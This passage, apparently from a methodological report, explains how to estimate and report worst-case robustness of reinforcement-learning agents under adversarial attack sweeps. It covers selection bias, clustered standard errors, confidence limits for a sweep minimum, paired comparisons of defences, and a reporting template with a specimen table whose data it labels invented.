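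For the ten averages used earlier (54, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 70, 75 and 82, each with a standard error of 2.83), the test keeps the lowest three at a significance level of 5% and gives 57.3. At 1%, it keeps the lowest five and gives 59.2 (own calculations). At 50%, it returns the sweep minimum, 54. Waltz and Okhrin designed the method for training agents, where they can adjust the level to suit the task. In a robustness report, the evaluator could move the score by several points by changing the level, which has nothing to do with the attacker. Like cross-validation, the method also gives a figure that does not correspond to any single attack. For most sweeps, publishing the sweep minimum beside a fresh-episode estimate is simpler and easier to check.

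### Held-out tuning in a pixel attack

Tuning an attack introduces the same bias, because the version that did the most damage in testing probably also benefited from luck. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) guards against this by tuning on one set of images and measuring on another. Its attack, GRS, may change a limited number of pixels in a photograph to any colour. It uses the gradient to propose pixel swaps and keeps only those that move the classifier closer to a mistake.

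The researchers compared nine settings of the attack on 500 photographs, using two classifiers and a budget of 50 pixels. They kept the best setting and then tested it on 1,000 other photographs, with three further classifiers that had played no part in that comparison. The gain is the drop in the classifier's accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with an earlier version of GRS:

| Classifier | Gain on selection images | Gain on evaluation images |
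|---|---|---|
| Salman ResNet-50 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Salman ResNet-18 | not used | 1.6 |
| XCiT-S12 | not used | 1.5 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | not used | 0.9 |

Selection bias would make the gains shrink on new images. The gain shrank for the Salman classifier but grew for the Wong classifier, and their average hardly changed, from 2.5 to 2.55 points. The growth for the Wong classifier was probably partly luck, since the evaluation gains in the table come from one random seed. Over the three seeds that the paper lists, the average gains are 2.5 points for the Salman classifier and 1.9 for the Wong classifier (own calculations), which are much closer to the gains on the selection images.

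The bias was small in this case for two reasons. All nine settings ran on the same photographs, which has the same effect as sharing seeds. The improvement was also large compared with the noise. Across the two classifiers, the chosen setting succeeded on 28 images where the earlier version failed, and failed on only three where the earlier version succeeded. Luck would matter much more when choosing among settings that differ by one or two images in 500.

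The smaller gains on the other three classifiers are weak evidence of selection bias. The gain on the standard ResNet-50 could be chance ($p = 0.15$). Two of the three also had less accuracy left to lose. The earlier version had already reduced the Salman ResNet-18 to 5.6% and the standard ResNet-50 to 4.2%, so gains of 1.6 and 0.9 points removed 29% and 21% of what remained. The gains on the two tuned classifiers removed similar shares, 23% and 29%. The share was much smaller only on XCiT-S12, at 5% (own calculations), perhaps because the tuning suits that classifier less well.

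Testing the tuned settings on new images shows whether the measured damage was partly luck, which every evaluator should want to know. Testing them on new classifiers shows whether they carry over to other targets, but an evaluator who tunes the attack against each defence separately doesn't need them to.

### Choosing the defence by its own sweep

Developers also select by score when they train many versions of a defence, sweep attacks against each one, and keep the version with the highest sweep minimum. They often publish that same minimum as the version's robustness. The published figure is then a maximum over noisy results, so it tends to be higher than the version would get in a second sweep. Van Hasselt warns that, in tuning generally, an algorithm reported at its best observed score will tend to do worse in later tests.

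Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions. Each has one clearly strongest threshold that reduces its true mean to 60, and the developer measures it over 50 episodes. Each version's sweep minimum is about right on average, but the highest of the 20 will be about 65.3, more than 5 points too high. If instead all ten thresholds leave every version with a true mean of 70, each sweep minimum averages 65.6 and the highest of the 20 averages about 68.5 (own calculations). The upward bias from choosing the version then offsets much of the downward bias from choosing the threshold. This offset is unreliable because the two biases depend on different things and rarely match.

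Andam and colleagues chose agents this way in both of their September 2026 papers, one on their training method Advis and the companion on treating robustness as a constraint. In the Advis paper, they selected "the configuration with the best robust performance" after the staged screening and the full sweep. They don't describe testing the selected agent again on fresh episodes. In the companion paper, they say they report the agent "with the best performance under attack".

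These steps push the reported scores upwards, but nobody has measured by how much. Neither description gives the number of agents that reached the full sweep. Noise between episodes probably contributes little, because each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes. For the Advis agent on the walking task, the standard error under the strongest attack is about 46 points. Even if 20 equally good agents had reached the last step, choosing the best would add only about 86 points to a minimum of 2,155 (own calculations, again treating interquartile means as ordinary averages).

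Luck in training the attackers could matter more than noise in the episodes. Choosing the agent with the highest minimum over the full sweep favours robust agents, but it also favours agents whose attackers happened to learn badly. Running the same attackers on fresh episodes would not expose this problem, since a badly trained attacker stays weak on new episodes. The evaluator has to train new attackers against the selected agent.

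The number of versions tried also matters, because a larger grid gives a method more chances to find both a good agent and a lucky one. In the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues list the settings they searched for each training method. A count of those settings gives at least 90 combinations for Advis and at most 72 each for SA-Reg and Radial, two of the older methods. The difference in luck between 72 and 90 equally good candidates would be tiny, but a developer who tries 100 versions of a new defence and three of an old one creates a much larger imbalance.

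Reporting the median agent, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids most of the upward bias, but it doesn't help with a claim about a particular agent that somebody intends to deploy. For that agent, the cleanest solution is to repeat the whole sweep with new attackers and episodes after choosing it, which doubles the computing time.

The evaluator can avoid extra training by dividing the attackers before looking at any results. If the evaluator trains each attack setting three times, as Andam and colleagues did for PA-AD, the attackers from one training run can be used to choose the agent and those from the other two to measure its robustness. If an attacker used for choosing did more damage to the selected agent than any other, the evaluator should run that attacker again on fresh episodes and count the result, because a real attacker could use the same attack.

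## Standard errors and confidence limits for the minimum

A fresh-episode estimate of 62 could come from 20 episodes or 2,000, so readers need a margin of error to know how much to trust it. The margin of error for a sweep minimum is harder to work out because the evaluator picks the setting after seeing the scores. The lower and upper confidence limits for the minimum also need different calculations.

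### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how much single episodes differ from one another. The standard error describes how far their average typically lies from the true mean. For $n$ independent returns with average $\hat J$,

$$s_G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(G_j-\hat J)^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_G}{\sqrt n}.$$

Running more episodes shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), a reinforcement learning study, makes the same distinction and adds that a paper may report both. Readers can't tell from a plus-or-minus sign alone which one is meant. If a paper gives a return of 5,000 ± 500 over 100 episodes and the 500 is a standard deviation, the standard error is 50.

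For a success rate $\hat p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Jiang's defended robot policy succeeded in 10% of 200 episodes at one step size, which gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points (own calculation). For language-model tests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the standard error and a second that applies only to scores of 0 or 1. Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the second formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

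The success-rate formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, where worst-case results often lie. If a policy under attack has no successes in 50 episodes, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a policy that succeeds 5% of the time would also fail all 50 episodes in about 8% of experiments. The exact 95% upper limit on the observed policy's success rate is 5.8% (own calculations).

### Which runs count as independent

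Dividing by $\sqrt n$ is right only if the $n$ scores are independent, and a robustness score can vary for several reasons:

- **Episodes.** The agent's choices, the attack and the environment can all be random within one run.
- **Environment seeds.** Several episodes may share a starting position or a game level, and an easy level raises all their returns together.
- **Attacker training.** A learned attacker trained again with a new seed may be stronger or weaker.
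- **Agent training.** The same training method produces a different agent each time.

The claim determines which of these belong in the standard error. For a claim about one finished agent, differences between training runs of the agent don't matter. For a claim about the method that produced it, they are often the largest source of error. Suppose an evaluator trains $A$ agents and runs $n$ independent episodes on each. If the agents' true means have a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$ and the episodes of any one agent have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$, the average over all the agents has a standard error of

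$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{A\,n}}.$$

For three agents with $\sigma_A = 300$ and $\sigma_E = 500$, the standard error is about 196 with 10 episodes per agent, 178 with 50, and 173 with 1,000. It can't fall below $300/\sqrt 3 \approx 173$, however many episodes the evaluator runs. Training 12 agents and running 50 episodes on each would reduce it to 89. An evaluator who pooled 3,000 episodes from three agents and divided by $\sqrt{3000}$ would report a standard error of about 10 (own calculations).

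The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group of related scores before squaring them. With $N$ episodes in all, an overall average of $\bar G$ and clusters $c$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{j\in c}(G_j-\bar G)\Big)^2}.$$

Miller's version differs only by a negligible correction. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

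The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. For three agents whose averages have a standard deviation of 300, it gives a standard error of 141 rather than 173, because it in effect calculates the variance by dividing by the number of clusters instead of one less. With so few agents, it is safer to reduce each agent's results to one number and calculate an ordinary standard error from these. The multiplier for a 95% interval also has to rise from 1.96 to 4.30, the value from Student's $t$ distribution for three observations, which gives a margin of about ±745 points (own calculations).

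Attackers from repeated training runs count as extra settings in the sweep, because a real adversary could train several and keep the strongest. An ordinary standard error then describes only how precisely the evaluator measured those attackers. The evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure, including training the attackers and keeping the strongest, to find out how much the minimum would change with newly trained ones.

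Some defences train the agent and its attackers together. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) assigns a separate attacker to each training task and updates the attackers and the agent in the same rounds. Each training run is one cluster, because all its tasks shaped the same agent.

Language model tests also have clusters. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the paraphrases of a question as a cluster, by resampling whole questions.

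In a jailbreak test, all attempts at one harmful request form a cluster. Suppose an evaluator uses 100 requests, and the model's chance of complying is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. The average success rate then has a standard error of 5 points with one attempt per request, 3.3 with six, and 2.9 with 50. Wrongly treating those 5,000 attempts as independent would give 0.7 points (own calculations, using a variance formula from Miller). Making more than 50 attempts per request would barely reduce the standard error, so adding requests would help much more.

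Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable word. In an idealised version of the example, a request that worked 60% of the time would then always work, and one that worked 40% of the time would never work. The standard error would go back to 5 points, however often the evaluator repeated the requests. The evaluator would also be testing a system that behaves differently from the one in use.

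Setting the temperature to zero may not even make the results repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero.

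### Why the selected setting's standard error is not enough

Even a correct standard error for each setting doesn't give a correct interval for the minimum. An ordinary 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is meant for a setting chosen before the results came in. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the interval no longer has 95% coverage when the setting is chosen using the same data.

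Coverage can fall far below 95%. Suppose all ten thresholds in the running example have a true mean of 70 and the evaluator puts an ordinary 95% interval around the lowest average. The interval contains 70 only if none of the ten averages falls more than 1.96 standard errors below it, which happens in $0.975^{10} \approx 78\%$ of experiments. With 100 thresholds, the figure is 8% (own calculations). In nearly all the misses, the whole interval lies below the true value.

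Using the minimum's own standard deviation wouldn't fix this, because the problem is selection bias, which a standard deviation doesn't measure. With ten equal thresholds, the minimum's standard deviation is 1.7 points, less than the 2.8 for any one average, so an interval based on it would be narrower and would miss more often. Van Hasselt proves that the variance of an extreme average is never more than the sum of the variances of all the averages. In the running example, that limits the standard deviation to at most 8.9 points (own calculation), a bound too loose to be useful.

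### A lower limit and an upper limit

The evaluator can get valid limits by working out the two sides separately. Let $s_k$ be the standard error of the average at threshold $t_k$. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit for that threshold is

$$L_k = \hat J_k - 1.645\,s_k .$$

The lowest of these, $\min_k L_k$, is a valid 95% lower limit on $m_K$, the true minimum over the tested thresholds:

1. Let $k^*$ be the threshold with the lowest true mean. Whatever the data, $\min_k L_k \le L_{k^*}$.
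2. In at least 95% of experiments, $L_{k^*} \le J_{k^*} = m_K$.
3. So in at least 95% of experiments, $\min_k L_k \le m_K$.

The lower limit needs no correction for the number of thresholds. The threshold $k^*$ is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data, so its own limit has the usual 95% coverage. The lowest of all the limits is no higher than that one, so its coverage is at least 95%. If the lowest observed average is 65 and every standard error is 2.83, the lower limit is about 60.3.

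For any threshold $k$ chosen in advance, $U_k = \hat J_k + 1.645\,s_k$ is a valid 95% upper limit on $m_K$, since $m_K$ can't exceed $J_k$. But the lowest of ten such limits may be too low if even one $U_k$ falls below its $J_k$. When all ten true means are equal and the averages are independent, the lowest limit is too low in $1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ of experiments.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted 5% error among the ten thresholds. Each limit then has an error rate of 0.5%, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.576. For an observed minimum of 65, the upper limit is about 72.3. For a two-sided interval, the evaluator can allow 2.5% error on each side, which gives 59.5 to 72.9 (own calculations).

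A defender can use the lower limit, 60.3, to claim that none of the ten thresholds reduces the agent's mean return below 60.3. A critic can use the upper limit, 72.3, to claim that at least one of them reduces it to 72.3 or lower. An untested attack could reduce the mean return to 20, so the lower limit doesn't apply to the worst case over all permitted attacks, $m^*$. The upper limit applies to $m^*$ because $m^* \le m_K$, but it doesn't show how far below 72.3 the worst case lies.

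The difference between the limits grows with the size of the sweep. Andam and colleagues measured a minimum of 2,155 for their Advis agent over 2,328 attackers, with a standard error of about 46. If every attacker's average were equally precise, the 95% lower limit would be about 2,080 (1.645 standard errors below the minimum) and the Bonferroni upper limit about 2,340 (4.09 standard errors above it). These limits are our own calculations and treat interquartile means as ordinary averages.

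The rule for the lower limit comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer who needs a product to meet several standards, such as an upholstery fabric with nine requirements for properties like strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each requirement at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. A fabric that falls short on some requirement can be accepted only if it wrongly passes that requirement's test, so the risk of accepting it is at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, describe confidence sets that match such tests for comparing drugs.

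A robustness test requires the agent's mean return to stay above a floor at every threshold. Berger showed that, for the usual one-sided tests, the risk of wrongly accepting a product reaches the full 5% when the product only just fails one requirement and is very good on all the others. When several thresholds are equally damaging, the risk is far smaller.

Because of this caution, a good agent can fail a floor that its true mean exceeds. Suppose an agent's true mean is 70 at all ten thresholds. With 50 independent episodes at each threshold, it would pass a floor of 60 in about 74% of experiments but a floor of 65 in fewer than 1%. With 1,000 episodes at each, it would almost always pass the floor of 65 (own calculations). The defender can therefore establish a higher floor by running more episodes, without shrinking the sweep.

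### Correcting for unequal precision

The averages in a sweep often differ in precision, because some attacks produce more variable returns or get fewer episodes. In the same sweep of ten, suppose one threshold has an average of 65 with a standard error of 4, another has 67 with a standard error of 1, and the rest are much higher. Their Bonferroni upper limits are 75.3 and 69.6, so the upper limit on the minimum is 69.6, which comes from the threshold with the second-lowest average (own calculation).

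Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, developed this approach for economics, where the theory often gives many upper bounds on one quantity and the lowest of them is the most informative. They add a multiple of its own standard error to each estimate before taking the minimum:

$$\min_k\big[\hat J_k + c\,s_k\big].$$

They apply the method to a bound on the probability that college-educated people earn more than a certain hourly wage. The estimated bound was lowest, and least precise, for people with high scores on an aptitude test. After the correction, the lowest point was somewhere quite different. An attack sweep with few episodes at its extreme settings can mislead an evaluator in the same way.

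Chernozhukov and colleagues choose $c$ from the distribution of the largest standardised error over all the settings. This takes account of correlation, which Bonferroni's method ignores. When all the thresholds share seeds, an evaluator can simulate $c$ as follows:

1. For each threshold, subtract the average from every return.
2. Draw a random number from a standard normal distribution for each seed, and use the same number for that seed at every threshold.
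3. For each threshold, multiply the deviations by these numbers, average the products over the seeds, and divide by the standard error. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the value that 95% of the results don't exceed.

For ten averages with a correlation of 0.75, $c$ is about 2.28 instead of 2.58, and the upper limit falls from 72.3 to 71.4 (own calculation). Chernozhukov and colleagues also apply the correction only to settings that could plausibly be the minimum. Their selection rule is lenient enough that the probability of keeping the true minimum approaches one as the data grow. A threshold whose average is far above the rest then no longer loosens the limit.

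A smaller $c$ gives a point estimate that allows for selection bias. If $c$ is set so that the largest error is below $c$ half the time, the estimate is at or above the true minimum in at least half of experiments. For ten independent, equally precise averages, $c$ is 1.50 and the estimate is 69.2 (own calculation). This estimate is about right if all the thresholds are equal, but about 4 points too high if one is clearly the strongest and the evaluator hasn't first dropped the clearly weaker ones.

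### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

The bootstrap looks like an easy way to avoid these formulas. The evaluator draws 50 episodes with replacement from the 50 recorded at each threshold, averages each new sample, and takes the lowest of the ten averages. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the minimums as the confidence interval.

If the ten thresholds are equally damaging, this interval almost never contains the true minimum. The observed averages are already scattered around 70 by chance, and the lowest is about 65.6. Resampling scatters them again, so most of the resampled minimums fall below the observed minimum, even though the true minimum is 70. If the averages are independent and normally distributed with equal true means, the interval contains the true minimum in 88% of experiments with two thresholds, 31% with five and 0.5% with ten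 (own calculation). Running more episodes doesn't help, because the bias shrinks no faster than the width of the interval.

The bootstrap works when a small change in the data causes a roughly proportional change in the estimate. This fails when settings tie for the minimum, because the minimum has a sharp corner there. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that the standard bootstrap is not generally consistent for problems of this kind. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) reports simulations for the largest of several probabilities, in which coverage was below the intended level in small and moderate samples. It explains that the problem should persist in large samples when there are ties. *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (2024) notes that standard bootstrap procedures can work if one setting is the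 unique extreme.

Sweeps are especially prone to near-ties because thresholds close to the most damaging one do almost the same damage, and a finer grid includes more of these thresholds. The simulation of $c$ described above avoids the problem because it resamples the errors of the averages rather than the minimum.

Statisticians have also corrected the bootstrap, for example by resampling fewer episodes than the evaluator recorded or by first testing whether the leading settings are tied. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, tried such methods in simulated experiments with two options and found that the results depended heavily on tuning choices, such as how many observations to resample. They propose a method based on empirical likelihood that uses a test for ties only to set the width of the interval, and this method kept its intended coverage in all their simulations.

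### Intervals for the attack that was selected

Berman and colleagues distinguish two quantities that an experimenter might want to know about a winner. For a sweep, these are the true minimum over the tested settings, $m_K$, and the true mean under the selected setting, $J_{\hat k}$. The errors are related by

$$\hat m_K - m_K = \big(\hat m_K - J_{\hat k}\big) + \big(J_{\hat k} - m_K\big).$$

The last term, which they call regret, is how much weaker the selected attack is than the strongest one in the sweep. If the observed minimum is 65 and the true means are 69 for the selected attack and 67 for the strongest, the reported figure is 4 points too low as an estimate of the selected attack's mean but only 2 points too low as an estimate of the sweep's minimum. Berman and colleagues found that a correction that works well for one of these quantities can work badly for the other.

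Conditional inference gives an interval for $J_{\hat k}$ without running new episodes. Because the selected average had to be lower than all the others, the calculation uses only the part of its normal distribution consistent with that. Berman and colleagues attribute the method for winners to Andrews and colleagues (2024), and warn that the interval can become extremely long, or even infinite, when the leading options are close.

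In the running example, the interval is much longer when the two lowest averages are close. With a lowest average of 65 and the next at 75, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 69.7, about the same as if the evaluator had chosen the threshold in advance. With the next average at 66, the limit is about 89 (own calculations), far above the Bonferroni limit of 72.3. Because the interval can be so long, Andrews and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses a simultaneous interval to cap its length. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid more stable than the resampling methods but too conservative.

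Newer methods are designed to shorten the interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes one that corrects only for the options that could plausibly have won, and a later refinement that makes the interval asymmetric. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods, with winners almost as good as those from ordinary selection. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) also combines randomization with a conditional interval, and compares four intervals for a winner, all with the intended coverage.

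These methods are most useful when nobody can collect more data, as in a finished clinical trial. An evaluator with a simulator can usually run the selected attack on fresh episodes and calculate an ordinary one-sided limit. If 100 fresh episodes average 68 with a standard error of 2, the upper limit is 71.3. This limit needs no correction for the size of the sweep and is valid for the selected attack, $m_K$ and $m^*$. The lower limit on $m_K$ still has to come from all ten thresholds.

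### Error bars at each budget and bands for the whole curve

A plot of the pointwise minimum against the budget needs limits at every budget. A 95% limit at each one is enough for a reader who chose a single budget beforehand, but not for a statement about the whole curve. With eight budgets and independent results, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 34%.

A simultaneous band covers the entire curve with 95% probability. For the lower edge, the evaluator has to correct for the eight budgets but not for the ten thresholds at each, so the multiplier is 2.50. Where the observed minimum is 65, this puts the lower edge at 57.9. For the upper edge, the Bonferroni correction has to cover all 80 averages, so the multiplier is 3.23 and the edge is at 74.1 (own calculations). If the evaluator uses the same seeds at every budget, simulating the multiplier will usually give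 a narrower band.

The evaluator can often tighten the band's upper edge. The true worst case can't rise as the budget grows, so an upper limit on it at 50 strikes also holds at 100. If the upper edge is 60 at 50 strikes and 66 at 100, the evaluator can lower the 66 to 60 when making a claim about $m^*$.

Some claims about the whole curve need no correction for multiple testing. To show that the agent's mean return stays above 50 at every tested budget and threshold, the evaluator can test each of the 80 combinations at the 5% level and require every test to pass, as in Berger's fabric example. A claim that the return falls below 50 somewhere on the curve does need a correction, because a false positive in any one of the 80 tests would be enough to support it.

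### Testing the difference between two defences

Readers often want to know whether defence A is more robust than defence B. Checking whether the two error bars overlap is a poor test, since two 95% intervals can overlap even though the difference is significant. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself:

1. Run sweeps of the same size and range against both defences, with the same number of episodes, and tune the attack against each.
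2. Select the strongest attack on each defence. The two attacks may have different settings.
3. Run each defence under its own strongest attack on the same fresh set of environment seeds.
4. For each seed, subtract B's return from A's, and calculate the average and standard error of these differences.

Sharing the seeds makes the test more sensitive, because the subtraction removes the luck that both returns have in common. If $r$ is the correlation between the paired returns,

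$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Suppose A averages 5 points more than B over 100 fresh seeds, and each average has a standard error of 2. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 2.83 and the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2 and the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 (own calculations). Pairing has halved the variance, as if the evaluator had run twice as many episodes. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third for the same correlation, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip, since his own formula gives a half.)

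The same applies to success rates. Suppose A succeeds in 60% of 200 paired episodes and B in 53%. A succeeds where B fails in 24 episodes, and B succeeds where A fails in 10. The standard error of the 7-point difference is 4.9 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 2.9 points if the evaluator accounts for it (own calculation), so the difference is significant only in the paired test.

The evaluator should work out the number of episodes beforehand. With a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between paired episodes, the evaluator needs about 126 fresh episodes per defence for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5% level. Without pairing, the evaluator needs about 251 per defence (own calculations).

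This test compares the defences under the two attacks that the sweeps selected. If the sweep against A failed to select its strongest attack, A gets an unfair advantage. A stricter test requires A to beat B's result under every attack in A's sweep. The evaluator selects the strongest attack on B, then runs that attack on B and every attack in A's sweep on A, using fresh seeds. If A's return is significantly higher in all $K$ comparisons, each at a one-sided 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that A's true sweep minimum is higher than B's. By Berger's argument, this needs no correction for $K$. The conclusion still covers only the attacks in the sweeps.

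If the claim is about two training methods, the agents are again the units of analysis. With three agents per method and a between-agent standard deviation of 300, the difference has a standard error of 245, and the 95% margin is about ±680 (own calculation). A lead of 500 points would be inconclusive, no matter how many episodes the evaluator ran or how carefully the evaluator paired them.

A confidence interval cannot make it valid to compare two different quantities, such as success within one attempt against A and success within ten against B. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one.

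### What recent guidance recommends

Advice on error bars in AI research has become fairly consistent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, traces this advice to work on reinforcement learning. According to its summary, Henderson and colleagues (2018) found that random variation made reported improvements hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable, and recommended interval estimates and averages that resist outliers. The study follows recommendations to run each task several times and to calculate in advance how many runs a comparison needs.

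The interquartile mean is one of those outlier-resistant averages, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also lists it among Agarwal and colleagues' tools. It is a reasonable way to summarise typical performance over many training runs, but not over episodes under an attack, for the reason given earlier.

Miller recommends reporting the standard error in parentheses beside each score, along with the number of questions and, if the questions are grouped, the number of clusters. For comparisons, he recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered and paired statistics for language-model tests.

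*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error were 50% too small, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 67% of the time (own calculation).

According to a conference checklist included in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), researchers should state whether their error bars show the standard deviation or the standard error, which sources of variation the bars cover, and how they calculated them. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. For example, if a strong attack leaves a success rate of 2% in 50 episodes, the usual formula gives a lower limit of about −2% (own calculation).

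*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* adds that the unit of resampling should match the source of variation. Repeated outputs on one task measure the system's randomness, and new tasks show how far the result generalises. The paper also recommends that researchers separate a typical attempt from the best attempt within a budget.

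## Writing up a sweep and checking someone else's

A worst-case figure is useful only if readers can tell which attacker it describes and how precisely the evaluator measured it. The usual advice on error bars covers precision. For a sweep, readers also need to know what the evaluator tried and how they selected the setting that produced the headline number.

### A reporting template

The later items in this list mean little without the earlier ones, so the order matters:

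1. The threat model, including the budget, what the attacker can see, how long it can practise against the agent, and whether it must fix its setting before the episode starts.
2. The attack parameters, with the range and spacing of each, and the total number of settings.
3. The number of episodes and seeds at each layer: trained agents, attackers trained per setting, environment seeds, and episodes per seed. The evaluator should also state whether the settings shared seeds.
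4. The rule for selecting a setting, such as the lowest mean return, and whether the evaluator fixed it before the sweep.
5. The average return and standard error under every setting, as a table or a curve.
6. The sweep minimum and the setting that produced it.
7. The fresh-episode estimate for that setting, with its standard error and number of episodes.
8. Confidence limits, with a statement of what each one covers (the tested settings or every permitted attack).
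9. Whether the selected setting was at the edge of the grid, and what happened if the evaluator extended it.

Papers often make mistakes when listing the settings. Andam and colleagues complain that earlier work often leaves out the tuned settings or the ranges searched. Zhang and colleagues describe their search for the strongest learned adversary in two different ways. In one part of their appendix, the settings they varied include PPO's clip range, which limits how far each update can move the attacker's policy. Another part leaves out the clip range and includes whether the learning rate shrinks during training. A reader trying to repeat the search would have to guess which list is right.

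Counts of attackers can mislead too. In their companion paper, Andam and colleagues write that each of their 2,328 attackers has a different configuration, although their grids contain only 776 configurations. A report should give both the number of attackers and the number of distinct configurations.

The evaluator should also publish the return of every episode. Andam and colleagues released a software library, advrl, that saves these returns for each seed, along with the list of seeds and the attack configuration. With such files, a reader can recalculate any average, check whether episodes with the same seed have similar returns, and compare two defences seed by seed if both were tested on the same seeds.

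### A specimen report

The following report covers the running example, with ten thresholds and 50 episodes at each. All the data are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | White-box attacker. It can change each pixel by at most 1% of its range, on at most 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. It can practise on a copy of the agent but must fix its threshold before the episode starts. |
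| Settings | Strategically-timed attack at 10 thresholds, from 0.0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. All other settings stay the same. |
| Episodes and seeds | One trained agent, 50 episodes per threshold, a different seed for every episode (seeds 1 to 500) |
| Selection rule | Lowest mean return, fixed before the sweep |
| Return without attack | 90.0 (standard error 2.8, 50 episodes, seeds 901 to 950) |
| Sweep minimum | 54.0, at threshold 0.4 |
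| Fresh-episode estimate | 57.0 at threshold 0.4 (standard error 1.0, 400 episodes, seeds 501 to 900) |
| Upper limit, one-sided 95% | 58.6, for the worst case over all permitted attacks |
| Lower limit, one-sided 95% | 49.3, for the lowest true mean among the ten thresholds only |
| Edge of the grid | The selected threshold is inside the range. The sweep has no thresholds between the ten listed. |

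Every average in the sweep has a standard error of 2.8:

| Threshold | Mean strikes per episode | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 61 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 38 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82 |

The evaluator may then state:

> With at most 100 strikes per episode, the timed attack at threshold 0.4 reduced the agent's mean return from 90 to 57.0 (standard error 1.0, 400 fresh episodes). The agent's worst-case mean return under this threat model is therefore at most 58.6, with 95% confidence.

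The evaluator cannot claim that the worst case is 57.0, because a permitted attack outside the sweep could do more damage. The fresh estimate is 3 points above the sweep minimum. The difference has a standard error of 3.0 (own calculation), so a gap of this size is unsurprising, and selection bias would tend to make the fresh estimate the higher of the two.

The lower limit is much further from the estimate than the upper one because it comes from the 50-episode averages. An evaluator can raise it by planning in advance to divide the 5% error between the two sets of data. At 2.5% each, the fresh episodes give a lower limit of 55.0 for threshold 0.4. The sweep gives limits for the other nine thresholds, the lowest of which is 52.5 at threshold 0.3, so the lower limit for all ten is 52.5 (own calculation). To raise it further, the evaluator would have to run more episodes at 0.3 rather than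 0.4.

### The same result with only the minimum

A defective report of the same sweep might consist of one sentence:

> The agent is robust to timed attacks, with a worst-case return of 54 over ten thresholds.

This sentence could describe very different agents. With 50 episodes per threshold, 54 is the expected sweep minimum for an agent whose true mean is about 58 at every threshold. With five episodes, that true mean would be about 68. If the evaluator instead took the lowest return within each episode, an agent with a true mean of about 85 would score 54 (own calculations, assuming normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 20). Or one threshold might really reduce the return to 54 while the others do little harm.

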